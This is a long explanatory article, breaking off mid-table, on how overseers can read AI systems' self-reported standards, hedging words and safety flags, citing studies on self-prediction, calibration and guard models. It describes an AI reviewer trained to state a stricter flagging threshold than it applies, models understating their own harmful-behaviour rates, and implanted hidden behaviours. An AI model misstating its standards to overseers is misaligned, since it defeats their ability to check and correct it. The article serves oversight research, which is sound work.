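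Prediction errors were most common on requests that Gondil had labelled "likely harmful". Sonnet 4's error rate was 20.7 per cent on these and 9.0 per cent on those labelled "borderline". The models refused 57 per cent of the "likely harmful" requests and only 0.3 per cent of the "borderline" ones, so their boundary ran through the "likely harmful" group. In most of the errors in that group, the model predicted that it would refuse but didn't. Over the whole set, Sonnet 4 made 60 errors of this kind and only 3 of the opposite kind, so a reader who relied on its predictions would think it stricter than it is. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with 45 errors of the first kind and 55 of the second.

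The models' ranking depends on what counts as a refusal. The Claude models and GPT-5.2 often decline part of a request and help with the rest. When Gondil counted only full refusals, their accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points, and GPT-5.2 fell to 56.8 per cent, below Llama's 79.7. Gondil spot-checked the classifier and found complete agreement on clearly safe requests, but gave no figure for cases near the boundary, where partial refusals are hardest to label. An overseer who asks "Would you refuse?" should therefore specify whether partial help counts as a refusal.

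Some models' confidence was useful for deciding which predictions to check. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85 per cent of its predictions, so an overseer could accept those and check the rest. This would backfire with Llama, because its most confident predictions were less accurate than its predictions overall.

### Asking what would reverse the verdict

The third question is the most direct one about the threshold, and models answer it poorly. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used prediction tasks with few enough possible inputs to check every one. In one task, a model had to predict from a person's age and education whether they earned over $50,000. There were only 1,920 possible cases, so the researchers could collect the model's prediction for each and see exactly where its boundary lay. They then asked the model to change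 a case so that its own prediction would flip, and submitted the changed case in a fresh context.

When the instructions didn't limit the size of the change, 97 per cent of the changes on the income task flipped the prediction, averaged over seven models from 2024 and 2025. But the changes were much larger than necessary. When o3 had to alter a house so that o3 itself would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house possible 46 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36 per cent of the changes on the income task flipped the prediction. Across all tasks, the models found the smallest sufficient change 15 per cent of the time.

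An unstable boundary doesn't explain these failures. Of Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes on the income task, 91 per cent also failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. In the 30 reasoning traces that Mayne and colleagues read, DeepSeek-R1 70B treated the boundary as some other model's, and none of the traces included reasoning about how DeepSeek-R1 70B itself would answer. Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent.

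A safety reviewer could fail in the same ways, by giving an answer that is uninformative or one that is wrong. If it says "I would call this safe if the database were empty", that is probably true, but an overseer learns almost nothing about the threshold from it. "I would call it safe if the chance of loss were 8 per cent instead of 10" would be very informative, but the overseer shouldn't believe it before submitting the edited case to see whether the reviewer calls it safe.

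The overseer may find it easier to propose a change and ask whether it would alter the system's answer. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built thousands of such questions from experiments on real prompts. In one experiment, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when its parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". Training two models on such questions clearly improved their answers about new cases. But the trained models did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts without access to the models themselves.

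### Self-knowledge or a general picture of AI systems

That comparison bears on a disagreement over whether these answers partly reveal the standard the system applies or are plausible text fitted to the question, drawn from what the model has learned about AI assistants in general. An overseer needs to know which is closer to the truth, because in the second case a strict system and a lenient one would give the same answer.

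The first view has some experimental support. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as whether a number would be even. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 33 to 49 per cent. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's answers from the same facts, but the first model still predicted itself better. For example, Llama 70B predicted its own answers 17 points more accurately than GPT-4o did. The models failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a story they would write.

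Models can also describe behaviour they learned in training. According to *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models could then state "The code I write is insecure". Plunkett's *Self-Interpretability* (2025) is closer to the question of thresholds. Plunkett trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they chose between, and the models reported those weights accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, including for decisions the models hadn't learned through fine-tuning. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from the question, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. A model that can report a weight might also be able to report a cut-off.

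But other results favour the second view. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison between self-trained and outside predictors with two 8-billion-parameter models and found no advantage for self-prediction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, cites the objection that Binder's result needn't come from models looking inward, because models predict similar models better and every model is most similar to itself. Lindsey thinks models have privileged access to their own learned abstractions, but agrees that these results don't show that models are aware of their own processing.

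Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well, so the models could have succeeded without using their internal states. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) urge similar caution about experiments in which a model detects interference with its activations. Their 32-billion-parameter model could usually identify which of nine sentences had had its activations altered, but a simple classifier could get the same information from the activations. Success at that task therefore doesn't imply that a model can report on the rest of its processing.

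The broadest test so far is *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which measured the behaviour of 12 models in nine evaluations. One evaluation recorded, for each exam subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. Blandfort and Pawar then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated them with the measurements.

| Who answered, and about whom | Given only a description | Given the exact test questions |
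|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | +0.10 | +0.35 |

The comparison unfairly favours the last row, because averaging several models' answers removes noise. But individual models' answers also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as their own (+0.27). The models did behave differently from one another, especially in evaluations of agents that had to follow a policy, so accurate self-reports could have fitted a model's own behaviour better than that of others. Frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves, though the margin of error doesn't rule out a small improvement.

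These results make Gondil's high d′ values weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Gondil's requests ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful, and anyone familiar with AI assistants could guess many of the refusals. Gondil didn't check how well another model would have predicted them.

Whether models have privileged access to their own policies isn't settled. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from its own benchmark that frontier models do, though the ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. Blandfort and Pawar's controls seem more relevant to untrained answers about safety standards. They suggest treating a stated standard as a guess about AI systems in general until tests on real cases support it.

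### A test that would separate the two views

The clearest test would be to change a model's threshold by training, as Dong and colleagues did, and see whether its stated threshold changes too. A researcher could train a strict and a lenient copy of one model, without using any text that describes the change, and ask each copy what chance of data loss it calls risky. The ladder would then measure each copy's actual threshold.

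Suppose two copies of a model have measured thresholds of 3 and 20 per cent. If the figures they state are clearly different and in the right order, the copies have some access to their own standards. If both state about 5 per cent, they are giving a general answer. The question should ask for a number, because training that makes a copy more likely to say "Yes" would also change its answers to yes-or-no questions about itself. The original model should also see a sample of each copy's verdicts and predict the others, to check how much an outsider can work out.

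Evidence is mixed on whether a model's self-descriptions keep up with changes in its behaviour. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour through further training, its self-predictions followed the new behaviour. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training also changed that behaviour, and the models' self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before. Neither study tested a model's threshold for using a safety word such as "unsafe".

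### Incentives to misstate a standard

A system may also misstate its standard because training rewards it for doing so. Suppose a developer rewards a reviewing agent for rarely interrupting users, while the people who rate its conversations prefer answers that sound careful. The agent could learn to flag only actions with at least a 20 per cent chance of loss but state that it flags anything above 1 per cent. Training would reward both behaviours as long as nobody compared the stated threshold with what the agent flags.

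Blandfort and Pawar found a bias in this direction. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower when a question was about themselves than when the same question was about AI agents in general. For capability, where a high score is flattering, they predicted higher scores when the question was about themselves. The claims of absolute refusal in Mittal's study could be another example.

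None of this shows that the models knew the truth and hid it. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey method in which respondents report only a count, so they can admit something without being identified with it. Where direct questions had failed, this method recovered nothing either. That suggests the models didn't know the truth, although Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully rule out strategic misreporting.

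Asking instead about AI agents in general removed much of the bias without making the predictions less accurate. Asking a model which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour raised the correlation from +0.04 to +0.22. An overseer could ask which of two commands an agent would be more likely to flag, but the answers would only show how the agent ranks commands. The overseer would still have to measure where in that ranking flagging begins.

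Developers can also train models to admit when they have given a false answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method that uses 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The model learns to say honestly whether its previous answer was true. Because of the even split, a model that confessed every time would be wrong half the time. But a model can pass this training by checking the fact itself, and it can't look up its own threshold in the same way.

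Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, add a small set of trained weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. Their method detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, such as giving harmful advice only on a certain topic. An earlier method missed some of the behaviours and consistently described wrong ones in their place. The new method roughly halved the rate of false descriptions but didn't eliminate them, so an admission still needs checking in a fresh context, like any other answer.

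## Reading "uncertain" and other words for likelihood

Words such as "uncertain", "unlikely" and "possible" seem easier to translate into a probability than "risky", but three different probabilities are easily confused: the number a system gives when asked what the word means, how often its answers are right when it uses the word, and the number a reader infers. A system could define "uncertain" as a 50 per cent chance and be right on 70 per cent of the answers it calls uncertain, while its readers infer 36 per cent.

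### The number a model gives for a word

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to rate eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", on a scale from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several small open ones, and each rated every expression ten times. The researchers compared the ratings with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

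On average, the models put the words in the same order as people do, and they matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Few readers may have 37 in mind, because some people take "possible" to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50.

Most of the other words also had higher averages for the models than for people. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models' are about 5 points higher per word on average. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference is only about 1 point per word. The upward bias was just 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive words. That difference is barely significant, and Petridis and colleagues call it suggestive, though the paper's summary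 stresses the bias for negative words.

Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models' answers steadier but increased the disagreement between models. It also led GPT-5.4-nano to sometimes reverse the scale when rating "impossible", and it once led gpt-oss-20b to rate "almost certain" at 1 per cent, because the model was estimating how often the question's wording would occur in ordinary text. An overseer who asks a small model for such numbers should read a few of the explanations.

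The researchers also checked whether a model's numbers and words were consistent. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The roundtrip error is the average distance between the two numbers. A model that answered 50 every time would have an error of 25, and one that only ever returns k different numbers can't get much below 25/k. GPT-5.4 returned nine different numbers, so its error couldn't be much below 2.8. It was 5.0.

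| Model | Roundtrip error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 |

In the paper's detailed results, only Mistral-7B clearly failed the test against chance, though Llama3-8B failed under the strictest correction. GPT-5.4-nano did worse than a model that always returns 50, but its numbers still depended on the input. These results don't fully support the claim in the paper's discussion that a few models, some of them proprietary, did no better than chance.

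Roundtrip errors matter when one system acts on another's reports. Suppose a reviewing agent writes "unlikely" for a 15 per cent chance and a second model must turn the word back into a number. The error may be small between two frontier models. But companies often use cheaper models as judges, and the policy study by Weng and colleagues used both GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 this way. The error could also be larger between two different models than in the roundtrip test, which used the same model in both directions.

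### When the model has its own opinion

Petridis and colleagues asked about words in isolation. In a report, the word is part of a claim, and a model's own view of the claim can distort how it reads the word. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave people and ten models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets", and asked what probability Maria had in mind. Nobody can check how many pets the boss has, so the reader's own knowledge shouldn't affect the answer. Eight of the ten models followed the human pattern, and seven of them agreed with the human population better than individual people did on average.

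The researchers then used claims that are plainly true or false, such as one about the capital of Peru. Whether the claim is true shouldn't affect the answer, because the question is still what the speaker believes. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average for false claims than for true ones. For "possible" the gap reached 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

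The same thing happened in ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies. One had found it "probable" that human activity drives climate change, and the other had found it "probable" that early vaccination raises the chance of autism. The first headline said that scientists "conclude" this, while the second said that the study "suggests" a "possible" link. The different wording may have served readers well, but it no longer showed that the two studies had expressed the same confidence.

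These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, if an overseer pastes a report into a second model and asks what "likely" meant, the model could answer with its own opinion of how likely the claim is. Keeping the word but replacing the claim with one the model can't judge would usually prevent this.

### The press figure of 80 per cent against 65

In *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, an article about his group's research, Kejriwal (2026) gives an example in which a model "might" use "likely" to mean 80 per cent while a reader might assume it means 65 per cent. The headline presents these numbers as a finding, and that claim has been widely read.

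For *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024), Tang, Shen and Kejriwal gave several models sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked for the probability of the event each described. Their human figures came from the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a survey of 123 people, most of them undergraduates. The survey's median for "likely" is 70 per cent, and the middle half of the answers run from 65 to 75. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4's median differed from the survey's by 15 percentage points.

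The paper gives the size of the gap but not its direction. In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article from the researchers' university about the published version, Ballon writes that GPT-4 leaned towards four-fifths where people thought of about two-thirds. GPT-4's median must therefore have been the higher one, at about 85%, with the human median at roughly 70%. The gap in the headline figures is right, but both figures are slightly wrong.

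The headline is more misleading about what models mean when they use the word themselves. GPT-4 was interpreting a sentence someone else had written, so the result doesn't show how sure GPT-4 is when it writes "likely", or how often it is right.

Current systems also may not show the same gap. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newer models tested by Petridis and colleagues were only about 5 points above people on "likely" and "unlikely" together, though against a different human benchmark. In the older study, GPT-4's answers did not differ significantly from people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". The 2024 version of that study found significant differences for 12 of 17 phrases with GPT-4 and 11 with GPT-3.5, while Ballon gives 13 of 17 for the published version. *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases in a coordination game* (Maloney, Dal Martello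 and colleagues, 2024), another early study, covered investment and medical advice. According to Belem and colleagues' summary, it found that GPT-4 differed from people about as much as people differ from each other, or less.

Tang and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from data to words, which is closer to how a system produces a report. They showed GPT-4 the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would be below 99, choosing from "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" and "almost certainly not". In their example, 12 of the 20 heights are below 99, so "maybe" or "likely" would be reasonable. GPT-4 did better than random on all four consistency measures. But one of these only checks that the word never moves the wrong way as the evidence gets stronger, and GPT-4 scored very well on it by choosing the same word every time,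 which gives a reader no information about the evidence.

### How often the answers are right

To learn how often a model is right when it says "uncertain", someone has to collect answers that contain the word and check them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called VOCAL, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They prompted models to include phrases of doubt or confidence in their answers to questions about mathematics, science, medicine and everyday knowledge, extracted the phrases, and recorded whether each answer was right. VOCAL then gives each phrase a value between 0 and 1, chosen to best predict whether the answers were right.

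For an answer with several phrases, the method averages their values. "I'm not completely confident, but I think" contains two phrases, so its confidence c is the mean of both. The loss for that answer is

L = −z log c − (1 − z) log(1 − c)

where z is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A right answer costs little when c is close to 1 and a lot when c is close to 0. A wrong answer does the reverse. VOCAL adjusts the values of all the phrases until the average loss is as small as possible.

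When every answer contains only one phrase, the best value for a phrase is the share of answers containing it that are right. If a phrase appears in n answers and k of them are right, giving it the value c makes the total loss −k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c). Setting the derivative to zero gives k/c = (n − k)/(1 − c), so c = k/n.

In this invented example, the last column comes from a table that Duan and colleagues compiled from earlier studies of people.

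| Phrase | Answers | Right | Share right | Value for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 500 | 475 | 95% | 96% |
| Likely | 300 | 252 | 84% | 66% |
| Uncertain | 100 | 70 | 70% | 36% |
| Not sure | 5 | 1 | 20% | 42% |

A reader who uses the human value of 0.36 for "uncertain" would expect about two in three of these answers to be wrong, but only 30 of the 100 are. The average loss on them is 0.85 with a value of 0.36 and 0.61 with a value of 0.70. This model uses "uncertain" for answers that are merely less reliable than its others, so a user who discarded them all would lose 70 right answers to avoid 30 wrong ones.

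The bottom row shows the problem with rare phrases. One right answer out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent. VOCAL therefore adds a second term to the loss, which pulls the values of similar phrases together:

γ Σ Wᵢⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)²

W is the similarity of two phrases, and γ sets how strongly that similarity pulls their values together. If "not sure" resembles a common phrase such as "not completely sure", its value moves towards that phrase's unless the data support a different one. Duan and colleagues got the best results with γ at 0.005, and both weaker and stronger settings did worse.

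The similarity measure looks like a weakness. It compares phrases by the three-unit sequences they share, and the units are presumably letters, since the phrases are so short. "Likely" and "unlikely" share four of their six distinct sequences, so W is 0.67, while "likely" and "probable" share none. The smoothing would then pull opposites together but not synonyms. With a small γ this hardly affects common words, but the smoothing is needed for rare ones. A measure based on meaning would be a natural replacement.

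VOCAL improved on the human table. The usual test is the area under the curve, the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 0.41 with the human values, worse than guessing, and about 0.6 with VOCAL's fitted values. In five of six comparisons, VOCAL beat two other methods that need only a single response. For DeepSeek-V3.1 on harder mathematics, it scored 0.715, against 0.567 for the better of those two methods. It was often about as good as methods that generate several responses and compare them, which takes more computation.

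These are modest levels of discrimination. At 0.715, a wrong answer still gets higher confidence than a right one more than a quarter of the time. The models had also been told to use such phrases and given a list of them, so the results may not hold for a system that hedges without being told to. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluated 80 models and found that confidence read from the wording of an answer was a better guide than either the number a model stated or the probabilities it assigned to its words.

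### What a fitted table can't tell

The values for individual phrases need more caution than the overall scores. For GPT-4o on science questions, Duan and colleagues list "sure" at 0.839, "very likely" at 0.355 and "likely" at 0.000. Taken literally, the last value would mean that every answer containing "likely" was wrong. They conclude that the model differs fundamentally from people, who put "very likely" at 0.853.

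But all the values in that list are multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly 1. The values for GPT-3.5 on the same questions are multiples of 1/25. That pattern would arise if the researchers had rounded the fitted values to two decimals and then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. If so, the 0.000 for "likely" means only that it tied with "might have" for the lowest rank, not that the answers were never right. The comparison with people in the paper's title would then be between values on two different scales.

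Some of the values also look like noise. On medical questions, GPT-3.5's value for "highly probable" is 1.000, while its value for "highly likely" is 0.008. "Not completely confident" has a value of 0.003 on medical questions and 0.760 on science questions. The lists also include "because" and "important", which don't express doubt. Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions per dataset, so many phrases probably appeared in only a few answers.

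The difference between medicine and science may also arise because the share of right answers depends on the questions as well as on the word. More data would not remove this effect. Suppose a model calls an answer uncertain whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent. On easy questions, most of those answers might fall just under the threshold and 75 per cent might be right, while on hard questions only 40 per cent might be right with the same threshold. A team that wants to know how often "uncertain" answers are right therefore has to measure this on its own questions, and again when the questions change.

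For the same reason, the share of "uncertain" answers that are right isn't the threshold. In the invented table, 70 per cent of the "uncertain" answers are right, but that is an average over all answers below the threshold, which could be 75 or 90 per cent.

Tables may transfer between models better than between tasks. When Duan and colleagues fitted values to one model's science answers and applied them to another's, the area under the curve was between 0.60 and 0.72. That is good enough to roughly rank a new model's answers until someone has checked a few hundred of them.

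### What a reader infers

People attach different numbers to these words, and any difference between models and an average person has to be judged against that spread. In the Illinois survey, the middle half of the answers for "unlikely" run from 10 to 30 per cent, so two ordinary readers can differ by a factor of three. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes a much larger online quiz, in which over 5,000 participants split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveys the higher probability. More than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, so a 5-point difference between models and people is smaller than the steps people often round to.

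The probability a reader infers from a phrase also depends on the severity of the event and the reader's view of the speaker, both of which Belem and colleagues list among the known influences. The same phrase suggests a higher probability when the outcome is worse. If a doctor says that a patient will "possibly" develop a condition, the patient infers a higher chance when the condition is deafness than when it is insomnia.

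*Tactful or doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) attributes this to politeness. A doctor who expects deafness might say "possibly" to soften the news, and patients allow for that by assuming a higher probability. News of insomnia needs less softening, so they take the word more literally. Readers may or may not assume that an AI system is being tactful. Assistants tend to write politely, but a one-word log entry leaves little room for tact, so the effect may be weaker there.

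Severity matters more for "risky" than for "uncertain" because it can affect both when an agent gives a warning and how likely the reader thinks the outcome is. Suppose an agent writes "this may lose data" whenever the expected loss exceeds a tenth of a day's work. It gives this warning for a test database holding one day's work once the chance of loss passes 10 per cent, and for a production database holding ten days' work once the chance passes 1 per cent. The reader doesn't know this rule and infers a 30 per cent chance of loss for the test database and, because the outcome is worse, 45 per cent for the production database.

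| | Work at stake | Agent's cut-off | Expected loss at the cut-off | Reader's estimate | Expected loss for the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test database | 1 day | 10% | 0.1 days | 30% | 0.3 days |
| Production database | 10 days | 1% | 0.1 days | 45% | 4.5 days |

The agent treats two cases just over the cut-off as equally serious, but the reader treats the second as 15 times as serious. The agent has already allowed for severity by lowering its cut-off. The reader allows for it again by assuming a higher probability, and then also weighs the size of the loss. An overseer can prevent this by asking the agent for the probability and the size of the loss separately.

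Petridis and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake. If a model gives a higher number for "unlikely" than a patient does, the patient will be too reassured when the model calls side effects "unlikely". The severity effect would work against this, at least for serious side effects, and it's unclear which effect would be stronger. Their argument also assumes that a model chooses its words according to the numbers it gives when asked. The fitted tables give some reason to doubt this, as does the fact that models generally describe their own standards poorly. Finding out whether "unlikely" reassures patients too much requires comparing the likelihood they infer with how often the side effects occur.

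### "I don't know" as a threshold

A system that replies "I don't know" has also compared its confidence with a cut-off, but it has withheld the answer. The table that Duan and colleagues compiled gives "don't know" a probability of 0.43, which describes how people rate a statement that someone hedges with those words. Such human ratings don't help when the system gives no answer to which the probability could apply.

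The cut-off ought to depend on what a wrong answer costs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests should state this cost in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If the system is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

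p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, and pt cancels from both sides, leaving p > t. So the system should answer only if its confidence exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 points when t is 0.75, and 9 points when t is 0.9.

Most tests have no penalty for wrong answers, which means t = 0. Any guess then scores better on average than "I don't know", so a developer who trains a model for such tests teaches it to guess.

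The rule also shows why a reader can learn little from "I don't know" alone. A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer when the target is 0.75 and decline when it is 0.9. With the higher target, the model says "I don't know" even when its answer would very probably have been right.

To test whether a system adjusts, an overseer can ask it the same questions under different penalties, each in a fresh context. In an invented example, a calibrated model faces 200 questions, 50 at each of four confidence levels (95, 80, 60 and 30 per cent). The last column is for a model that ignores the penalty and answers the 150 easiest questions every time.

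| Target t | Penalty for an error | Questions answered | Share right | Score | Score if it ignores the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 66% | 132.5 | 117.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 150 | 78% | 85 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 100 | 88% | 50 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 50 | 95% | 25 | −175 |

As the penalty rises, the model should answer fewer questions, which shows that its threshold moves, and a larger share of its answers should be right, which shows that it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it declines more often but the share of right answers stays at 66 per cent, it is declining at random. The overseer should also make the model guess on the questions to which it replied "I don't know". In the example, 57 per cent of those guesses would be right at a target of 0.9.

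The rule is only as reliable as the confidence it uses. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, on 2,487 questions from American medical exams. All of them consistently stated a confidence above 80 out of 100, whether or not the answer was right, and GPT-3.5 typically stated 100. A model that compared such numbers with a target of 0.75 would never decline to answer, and would behave the same way with a target of 0.5. The probability that each model assigned to its chosen answer was more informative, and was more often above 80 per cent for right answers than for wrong ones.

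These are old models, and they weren't given a penalty for errors. A current system may have a usable sense of its own confidence that its stated percentages don't reflect, so the test with several penalties is a better guide than asking for a percentage. A change of wording can move a threshold, as Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of system prompts found for refusals, but that doesn't show that a model moves it to the right place. A model told that each error loses 9 points might become more cautious and decline half of its questions when it should decline three quarters.

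For a system that passes the test, the penalties can also help locate its threshold for the word "uncertain". If it answers a question at targets of 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, its confidence is between 75 and 90 per cent. The overseer can group all the questions by confidence, then ask them again with no penalty and count how often the system calls its answer uncertain in each group. If it uses the word for most answers in the group between 50 and 75 per cent and for few in the group above, the threshold is somewhere near 75 per cent. This assumes that the system's confidence is the same in both runs. Adding targets around 0.75 would narrow the estimate.

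## Deciding what to do with a report when the threshold is unknown

An overseer often has to act on a flag before anyone has measured the threshold behind it. Suppose an agent reviews shell commands, 2 per cent of which would destroy work. Its discrimination (d′) was 2 in earlier tests, and the overseer assumes it still is. But the provider has since updated the model, and its criterion c could now be −0.5 (strict) or +1 (lenient).

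### What a flag means under each threshold

The strict agent would flag 93 per cent of harmful commands and 31 per cent of safe ones. The lenient agent would flag 50 and 2.3 per cent. Bayes' rule converts these rates into a chance of harm:

odds of harm after a flag = odds before the flag × H/FA

Before the flag, the odds that a command is harmful are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, H/FA, which is how many times more likely the agent is to flag a harmful command than a safe one. For the strict agent the ratio is 3.0, so the odds rise to 0.062, or a chance of about 6 per cent. Without a flag, the likelihood ratio is (1 − H)/(1 − FA).

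| | Strict (c = −0.5) | Lenient (c = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 commands | 321 | 32 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 3.0 | 22 |
| Chance of harm after a flag | 6% | 31% |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Chance of harm after no flag | 0.2% | 1.0% |

A flag from the lenient agent is about five times as likely to be right, but harm is also about five times as likely when the agent raises no flag.

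The strict agent's rates are realistic. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) tested a guard model that checks a chatbot's answer after each sentence. The guard stopped 95 per cent of harmful answers before they were complete, but it also interrupted 28.5 per cent of harmless ones. If 2 per cent of all answers were harmful, only about 6 per cent of the answers it interrupted would be harmful.

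These chances depend heavily on d′. If d′ were 1 instead of 2, a flag would mean a 3 per cent chance of harm under the strict threshold and 9 per cent under the lenient one.

### What a flag reveals about the threshold

Suppose the overseer considers the two thresholds equally likely before seeing any flags. The strict agent flags 32 per cent of commands and the lenient one 3.2 per cent, so a flag is ten times as likely to come from a strict agent. One flag therefore raises the probability of the strict threshold from 50 to 91 per cent. The chance of harm is then 0.91 × 6% + 0.09 × 31%, or about 8 per cent. Averaging the two chances would give 18 per cent, which is far too high.

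The commands that the agent didn't flag are evidence too. If the flag came after nine unflagged commands, the probability that the agent uses the strict threshold is only 29 per cent, and the chance that the flagged command is harmful is about 24 per cent. After 100 commands, the overseer would expect about 32 flags from a strict agent and three from a lenient one, so the count would leave little doubt about which threshold the agent uses. A mistaken base rate is unlikely to change this conclusion, because a lenient agent would produce 32 flags only if about 62 per cent of the commands were harmful.

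Linguists have modelled how people make a similar inference. As *Fixing free parameters*, a textbook chapter, points out, semanticists generally leave open how context sets the threshold for a word such as "expensive". Lassiter and Goodman proposed an answer in 2013 and developed it in 2017. In their model, a listener who hears "tall" infers the person's height and the threshold for "tall" together:

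P(x, θ | word) ∝ P(x) × P(θ) × S(word | x, θ)

Here x is the height, θ is the threshold, and S is the probability that the speaker would use the word given both. The speaker knows the height and chooses between the word and silence. The word takes some effort, so it is worth saying only if it would tell the listener enough. When silence is the only alternative and x is above θ, this gives

S = 1 / (1 + [P(x > θ)/q]^α)

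P(x > θ) is the share of people who count as tall, and q is the share at which saying the word is just worth the effort. The exponent α measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option. When x is below θ, S is zero.

A very high threshold is unlikely because few people would exceed it. A very low one is also unlikely because people would rarely bother to call someone tall if nearly everyone were. The listener therefore concludes that the person is probably taller than average, without settling on an exact threshold.

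The 91 per cent calculation assumes that the agent flags every command for which the evidence against it exceeds the threshold, which leaves out the agent's choice of whether to flag. Suppose that q is 10 per cent and α is 4. Under the strict threshold, 32 per cent of commands qualify for a flag, so a flag would give so little information that the agent would raise one for fewer than 1 in 100 of them. Under the lenient threshold, it would flag 99 per cent of the commands that qualify. Including this choice lowers the probability of the strict threshold after one flag from 91 to 9 per cent and raises the chance of harm from 8 to 29 per cent.

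The overseer therefore has to decide whether the agent is a cooperative speaker in this sense. A guard model that must label every command isn't, because it can't stay silent when a flag would be uninformative, so the first calculation suits it better. An assistant that adds warnings in its own words is more like a human speaker, but if its training rewarded caveats, it may add warnings that give the reader almost no information.

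The model also assumes that speaker and listener agree on what is normal. If half the commands in an agent's training data were unsafe but only 2 per cent are in the workplace where it is used, the agent might treat a flag as informative when it isn't. Lassiter and Goodman acknowledge that they simplify by assuming the speaker knows the true height, whereas an agent has only an estimate of the risk. They designed the model for words such as "tall" and note that "safe" and "dangerous" work somewhat differently.

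In Qing and Franke's (2014) account, when people apply such adjectives depends on how useful the words are, given the range of things being compared. On that view, an agent's threshold would suit its readers' needs, but readers can reasonably assume this only if someone has trained or adjusted the agent for them and the commands they see.

### When the threshold affects the decision

Doing nothing about a command costs p × L on average, where p is the chance of harm and L is the loss that intervening would avoid. If intervening costs K, it is worthwhile when

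p > K/L

Suppose a harmful command would destroy ten hours of work. The overseer could ask a colleague to check the command, which takes 12 minutes, or make a full backup first, which delays the work by 90 minutes.

| Intervention | K/L | Flag from a strict agent (6%) | Flag from a lenient agent (31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
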